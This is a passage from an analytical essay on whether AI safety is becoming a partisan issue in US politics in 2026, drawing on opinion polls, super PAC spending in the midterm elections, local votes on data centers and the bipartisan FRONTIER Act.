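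Despite these statements, Trump still opposed strong regulation at the end of the period, though he had become willing to admit that there was a danger to manage. That change helps Republicans in Congress, because a narrow testing bill is easier to defend when the president says he doesn't mind guardrails than when he calls the danger a hoax. Vance had also shifted since his speech in Paris, and his new line can move voters even if it is insincere. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, calls it "half-skeptical" and an act, though one that other Republicans might copy.

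Republican voters may not have noticed much of this. *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters whose sponsor is unclear, began on September 15, the day after the "hoax" remark. Among Republicans, 42% thought Trump put innovation ahead of safety, 28% thought he put safety first, and 30% weren't sure. While 77% approved of how he was doing his job, only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% had no opinion of it. Asked for their own priority, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats chose safety over innovation. The Republican subsample was small and the poll needs confirmation, but it suggests that Republicans had not learned from Trump to oppose AI safety.

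### What pollsters ask

Polls on AI appear to contradict one another partly because they measure different attitudes. A person can worry about AI without wanting more regulation, or want regulation without trusting the current government to write it. Someone who favors caution may change their mind if caution means the United States falls behind China.

The table separates these subjects. Its figures on concern and trust come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, and a later Pew survey (2026) covers American leadership. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The figures on regulation come from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026),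 by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

| Subject | What respondents said | Poll | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center, 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| Concern | More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center, June 2025, 5,023 adults | 50% | 51% |
| Concern | AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026, 2,140 adults | 54% | 76% |
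| Regulation | Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| Trust | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center, March 2025, 3,605 adults | 54% | 36% |
| China | Being the AI leader is important | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 54% | 34% |

The 2023 figures show that the parties' positions can reverse. Republicans were the more worried party under Biden, but by June 2025 the gap had closed as Republicans grew less worried and Democrats more so. The 22-point gap of September 2026 is in the opposite direction, but it comes from a different question, so these polls can't show how much opinion moved in between. People can also worry about AI for reasons other than its speed. A Republican in Albuquerque told Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that AI would be overused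 and could make people lazy, but that the speed "doesn't really bother me."

In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in each party. The parties disagreed much more about protecting the environment and competing with other countries. The question about human control was the poll's closest to AI safety, so the agreement is encouraging for safety advocates. But the question was also easy to agree with, because it didn't mention any downsides.

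More regulation has majority support in both parties, and in Navigator's poll Republicans were slightly more likely than independents to support it, at 61% to 56%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample, more than half of them must have supported this, even in the unlikely event that the other 14% of adults were all Republicans.

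The share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, according to Navigator. Over the same period, overall support for more regulation rose six points to 66%. The theory of party cues predicts that greater attention will divide voters, but so far it hasn't turned a majority of Republicans against regulation. Ten months is a short test, though, and overall support could rise even as the parties moved apart.

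In a Pew survey taken two months into Trump's second term, Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI more than Democrats did. At that time, regulation by the US largely meant regulation by Trump's administration. In the same survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, so their lower trust in the US doesn't imply that they dislike regulation.

### Would voters slow down if China didn't?

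Opponents of regulation most often answer safety proposals by pointing to China. In April 2026, Change Research, a polling firm with mostly progressive clients, asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter AI rules against the risk of China taking the lead. Most preferred stricter rules, Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans opposed regulation more than other voters did, but more of them wanted it than didn't.

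In a March 2025 poll of 2,299 voters, the firm had found that majorities in every party group supported stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Republican support may have slipped from a majority to a plurality since then, or the later question's mention of China may have made the choice harder.

A Fox News poll of registered voters supports the same conclusion. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025 eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Still, the 20-point gap in Pew's question about leadership suggests that the argument about China is the most likely to persuade Republicans, so a party leader who wanted them to oppose a safety bill would probably start with it.

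### Neither party owns the issue

Many voters trust neither party on AI, which suggests that they have not yet connected the issue with one party. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Only about half of each party's own supporters thought their side would do better. Other polls that September differed on which party was ahead. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a significant advantage among 1,074 likely voters, a surprising result from a pollster that tends to favor Republicans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) also found independents siding with Democrats on AI.

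Opinions of the companies have divided more clearly by party. The Harris Poll and Axios rank the reputations of America's most visible companies each year. In 2024 OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point in 2026, despite Trump's attack on the company that February. Apparently Republicans didn't follow his lead, or too few of them heard about the attack.

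In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. These figures measure change, not favorability, so a Republican who went from hating AI to disliking it would count among the 44%.

### Support for AI and the party in power

The sociologist Jason Jones has surveyed a new group of 11 Americans every day since April 18, 2024. In Jones's *Support for AI Development* (2026), they rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale, scored from −3 to +3. By May 31, 2026, 8,551 people had answered. Jones paid for the survey himself and recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays them to take part in research. The sample isn't fully representative, because only about 5% of respondents were 65 or over.

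Average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the last 30. It rose slowly until April 2025, give or take a few weeks, and then fell by roughly one point a year. Republican support passed Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Trump's election, and stayed higher. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party controls the government. He also mentions other possible causes, including Elon Musk's growing association with AI, which may have reduced Democrats' support.

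Pew's figures partly fit the idea that people worry more about AI when the other party holds power, since Republicans' concern was lower after Trump returned to office. But Democrats' concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while a Democrat was president, so something besides which party held power must have worried them.

Differences between the parties can also come from who belongs to them. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans in Gallup's surveys of workers used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025. The gap disappeared once they adjusted for education, industry and occupation. Their result concerns use rather than opinion, but the party gap in Jones's survey may also partly reflect age, because support fell faster among younger people, who lean Democratic.

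If Jones's hypothesis is right, opinion should change when a different party takes power. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and he plans to continue the survey until at least that June. But Democratic voters may not feel that their party is in charge of AI while Trump is still president, so a convincing test may not be possible until a Democrat holds the office.

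## Proposed remedies and how they fared in 2026

Safety advocates disagree about how to respond to the risk that AI safety will split along party lines. Most of their proposals are meant to prevent the split, though some advocates would accept it and ally with the left. Few of these ideas have had a fair test. The most expensive test came in the 2026 elections, when a network that Anthropic helped fund supported safety-minded candidates in both parties.

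### Neutral language and a single cause

Some advocates want the movement to describe AI's dangers in plain, universal terms and keep quiet about unrelated issues. A well-known AI safety researcher, for example, shouldn't also post about immigration or housing. The movement would still engage in politics, since liability rules and treaties are political. But each post on an unrelated issue annoys some people who might have agreed about AI. It also makes the danger less believable, because people can reasonably doubt that someone who took it seriously would spend time arguing about housing. For similar reasons, some advocates recommend that the movement neither merge with AI ethics nor attack it.

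Climate campaigners had about as universal a message as possible, but it didn't keep climate from becoming a partisan issue. Industries that stood to lose from climate policy had a reason to portray it as left-wing, and some AI companies have the same reason to portray AI safety that way. Supporters of the single-cause rule reply that climate activists made this easier by taking up other causes. They may have, but when Republicans attacked Biden's order on AI, they objected to its contents and to Biden having signed it, not to anything researchers had posted. Staying quiet about other causes, such as housing, is easy and probably helps a little, but it gives advocates no control over which party adopts their proposals.

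They also disagree about which causes are separate from AI safety. Some people fear AI mainly because it could give a few people enormous power over everyone else. For them, a warning about corporate or presidential power is part of AI safety, however partisan it sounds.

### Conservative arguments from conservatives

Voters take cues from people on their own side, so another proposal is for conservatives to make the case for AI safety to other conservatives, using reasons they already accept, such as national security or distrust of Big Tech. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, published two days after the November election, Trump's first press secretary, Sean Spicer (2026), urged Republicans to write Trump's AI accord into law and win the issue of AI safety by 2028. This approach gives Republicans an electoral reason to act and lets Trump take the credit, which may persuade more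 of them than warnings about catastrophic risk would.

But making a conservative argument for a policy can change the policy. The most familiar argument, that America must beat China, supports building AI quickly at least as much as building it carefully. Conservatives can also disown the group making the argument, as conservative outlets did with Humans First, even though a Tea Party veteran chairs it.

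Mike Rogers, the Trump ally who had called for slowing AI development, lost his Senate race in Michigan. According to Gage, the pro-AI group Alliance for a Better Future had spent about $1 million supporting him. Either the group didn't take his call for a slowdown seriously or it wanted a Republican senator more than it feared one who might regulate AI. Either way, the call did little to separate him from the industry's allies.

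### Shared facts

Advocates who admire the ozone agreement want the parties to argue from the same evidence. They propose a confidential database where AI companies would report incidents, modeled on American aviation's safety reporting system. They also suggest regular briefings for members of both parties and forums where experts and ordinary citizens discuss AI before party leaders take positions. They reason that if politicians all know what happened, it is harder for each party to invent its own version.

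Some evidence suggests that incidents can prompt politicians to act. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the Democratic representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted new rules on containing AI after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue," according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

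However, the climate dispute suggests that evidence isn't enough if people distrust whoever provides it, and AI companies control much of the evidence about AI. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said this forced the public to rely on METR's judgment more than it considered ideal. A Republican who accepts Trump's description of Anthropic as a "radical left" company has little reason to rely on that judgment. A confidential database might make the problem worse, because secrecy encourages companies to report incidents but stops skeptics from checking the reports.

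### Passing bills quietly

Because party cues need an audience, some advocates prefer to keep salience low and pass technical bills before most voters have heard of them.

Their opponents can do the same, and usually have more lobbyists. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, the Democratic representative Lori Trahan (2026) writes that after the Senate took the moratorium on state AI laws out of the budget bill, the White House tried to put it into a defense bill. Hashim and Irwin report that by October 2026 some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own AI bill in the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress.

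By then it was probably too late to keep AI policy out of public debate. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily in how they voted. A quiet approach could still work for a small measure, such as funding for a testing office, but not for a law that lets the government stop a company from releasing its best product.

### Joining the left

Advocates who would accept partisanship expect AI to threaten the jobs of educated professionals first, and those professionals lean Democratic. They think unions and students will protest against AI companies whatever safety advocates do, so advocates should join early and help decide what the protesters demand. Some also think the left's suspicion of corporations would have helped the movement, because fewer safety-minded people would have gone to work for companies racing to build AI.

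Many people on the left dislike AI because they think it doesn't work, which is a problem for this plan. Someone who considers AI a scam has no reason to worry about losing control of it. Bernie Sanders clearly doesn't think AI is a scam, but a movement concerned with deepfakes and electricity bills may give little attention to catastrophic risks even if its leaders believe in them. Part of the prediction was that blue-collar workers would side with AI companies because they would benefit from cheap services, but the populist right's hostility makes that look doubtful. After the November elections, an alliance with the left would at least offer access to the party that will run congressional committees, though ending a filibuster or overriding a veto would still require some Republican votes.

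Advocates can't follow all of this advice at once. An open alliance with the left would ruin a reputation for neutrality and embarrass conservatives making the case for AI safety to other conservatives. Publishing incidents draws public attention, which makes it harder to pass bills quietly, although private briefings for both parties would suit a quiet campaign. Neutral language and conservative arguments are easier to combine, because different people can use them with different audiences.

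### A super PAC for each party

Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, tried to win allies in both parties by spending on elections. It works with separate super PACs, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. If members of both parties owed their seats partly to this spending, neither party could easily call AI safety the other's cause. Brad Carson of Public First told CNBC that everybody "from pro-Trump to anti-Trump" recognized that government needed to be involved. Anthropic had given the nonprofit $20 million by July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and $40 million by the election, according to Gage.

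Its main opponent, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. It supports Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) includes Anthropic's donations in its total of more than $180 million in industry money. That seems fair, since Anthropic has a business interest in the rules even when it asks for stricter ones. That interest also gives Republicans who distrust the company a reason to distrust the candidates it helps.

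Much of the money went to a contest within one party, a Democratic congressional primary in New York. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's network defeated the candidate it disliked but did not get a winner who clearly disagreed with him.

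Gage reports that super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million by November 6, including $44.4 million from groups that wanted more restraint. Stan cites a different tracker that put the total at $79 million. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent, so it didn't lose because it ran out of money.

### What the November results can prove

Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance took a harsher approach than Public First, mostly campaigning against candidates in the hope of making the industry's support a liability. The table lists the general-election results that Gage reports, but omits the safe seats where Leading the Future also backed winners.

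| Group | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, Democrats | Supported Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) and Scott Wiener (California) | All four won |
| Public First, Republicans | Supported Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) and Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) | Only Ricketts won |
| Leading the Future | Supported Republicans Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina), and Democrat Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Only Moskowitz won |
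| Tomorrow Together | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |

The last two groups' record of 11 out of 11 is slightly inflated because it counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both opposed, twice. Nine of their ten targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Picking nine vulnerable Republicans and spending nothing might have produced nearly as good a record. A Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of the tenth target, California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but one race isn't much evidence that the groups' spending worked.

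The wave is also enough to explain why Public First's Democrats did better than its Republicans. Measuring the money's effect would require comparing the group's Republicans with others in equally close races who got no such help. Even that comparison could mislead, because these groups choose candidates partly by how likely they are to win. Molly White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) shows how much that choice can affect a group's record. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

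Some races also attracted money from several industries. Crypto groups spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from winning Husted's seat, according to White, but Brown won. In Nebraska they spent almost $13.5 million against Ricketts's opponent, so Public First can't claim much credit for its only Republican win.

In Moskowitz's Florida district, the two AI networks backed the opposite parties from those a left-versus-right split over AI would predict. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, and Public First supported Singer, the Republican. The Democrat won, as Democrats did in most close races that year.

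These results don't prove that Republican voters reject candidates who care about AI safety, since Republicans backed by the industry lost too. But Public First needed winners from both parties. It will begin 2027 with several new Democratic allies in Congress and very few new Republican ones, which makes it look more like a Democratic group than it intended.

### Votes against data centers

On the same day, voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Gage. Trahan cites these votes as evidence that Americans want rules for AI.

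Local limits on data centers are better evidence that people don't want one nearby than that they worry about AI safety. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes two examples from Semafor. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban on data centers in its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, placed conditions on large cloud companies that seek tax breaks. Neither measure requires anyone to test an AI model. A resident can vote for such a measure because of noise or electricity bills while thinking that talk of AI catastrophe is nonsense. Someone very worried about catastrophe might not mind where the building goes, since a model's danger doesn't depend on where the company trains it.

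The exit poll has a similar weakness, because it asked about AI and data centers together. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

Still, opposition to data centers could slow AI down whatever the voters' reasons. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity. People who want more time for safety research might welcome a slowdown, but bans would be a crude way to get one, because they would slow careful and careless developers alike and wouldn't make any model safer.

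### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is a more direct test of whether the parties can agree on AI safety. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, with Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin among its five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models would have to assess catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The bill would also set national standards to avoid differing state rules.

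This looks like a bargain between the parties that gives national rules to Republicans who dislike state regulation and audits to Democrats who want oversight. The election gave Democrats less reason to accept it. Trahan writes that strong safety and transparency requirements once seemed the best Democrats could hope for in a Republican Congress, but are now a minimum. She also praises the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, which a broad federal override could weaken.

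As of December 1, 2026, the bill had not become law, and Trahan was revising it. Her version would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and require reports of near misses as well as serious incidents. It would also let the government order a developer to fix a problem, or pause a model if the developer failed to adequately reduce a catastrophic risk. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

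Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He argues that Democrats would need only four Republican senators, that Republicans are now more willing to defy Trump, and that AI companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president. Trump might then sign a bill he would have rejected a year earlier, because he hates losing.

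Two days later, Hashim's publication, the AI news site Transformer, ran a less hopeful article by Irwin and colleagues, who predict that Democrats will split into several camps. Some want to ban new data centers, some want to begin with popular measures such as disclosure rules, and others favor the safety lobby's requests for independent audits. A party insider told them, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark."

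The skeptical forecast seems safer for early 2027. Hashim's forecast requires Democrats to unite behind a demanding bill, four Republicans to join them and Trump to sign it, and any of these could easily fail to happen. Trump restated his opposition to robust regulation about two weeks after Hashim made his forecast. A modest bill is more likely to pass, but Democrats may not want to use their new majority to pass one.

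Republican votes could come from either of two coalitions that Daniel Castro describes in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*. One would unite progressive Democrats with populist Republicans to restrain the industry. It might pause AI development, stop data center construction, tax AI companies heavily and regulate model safety. The other would unite pragmatists in both parties who want Americans to adopt AI faster. It would make data centers pay their share of electricity costs, fund AI safety research and support the federal office that tests AI.

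Castro prefers the pragmatists and warns that the populists would hold back American companies. The choice is harder for AI safety, because the populist coalition would accept much stricter rules but tie them to taxes and data center bans that many Republicans oppose. The pragmatic coalition is more likely to produce a bill Trump would sign, but Castro's agenda for it includes only research and voluntary support, with no power to stop a dangerous model.

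Obernolte's original bill fits the pragmatists' position fairly well, while Trahan's provision for pausing models moves it toward the populists'. If Obernolte and other Republicans support the revised bill, they will have accepted a stronger form of AI safety than their president has. If they withdraw, Democrats will have to find new Republican partners or settle for a weaker bill.
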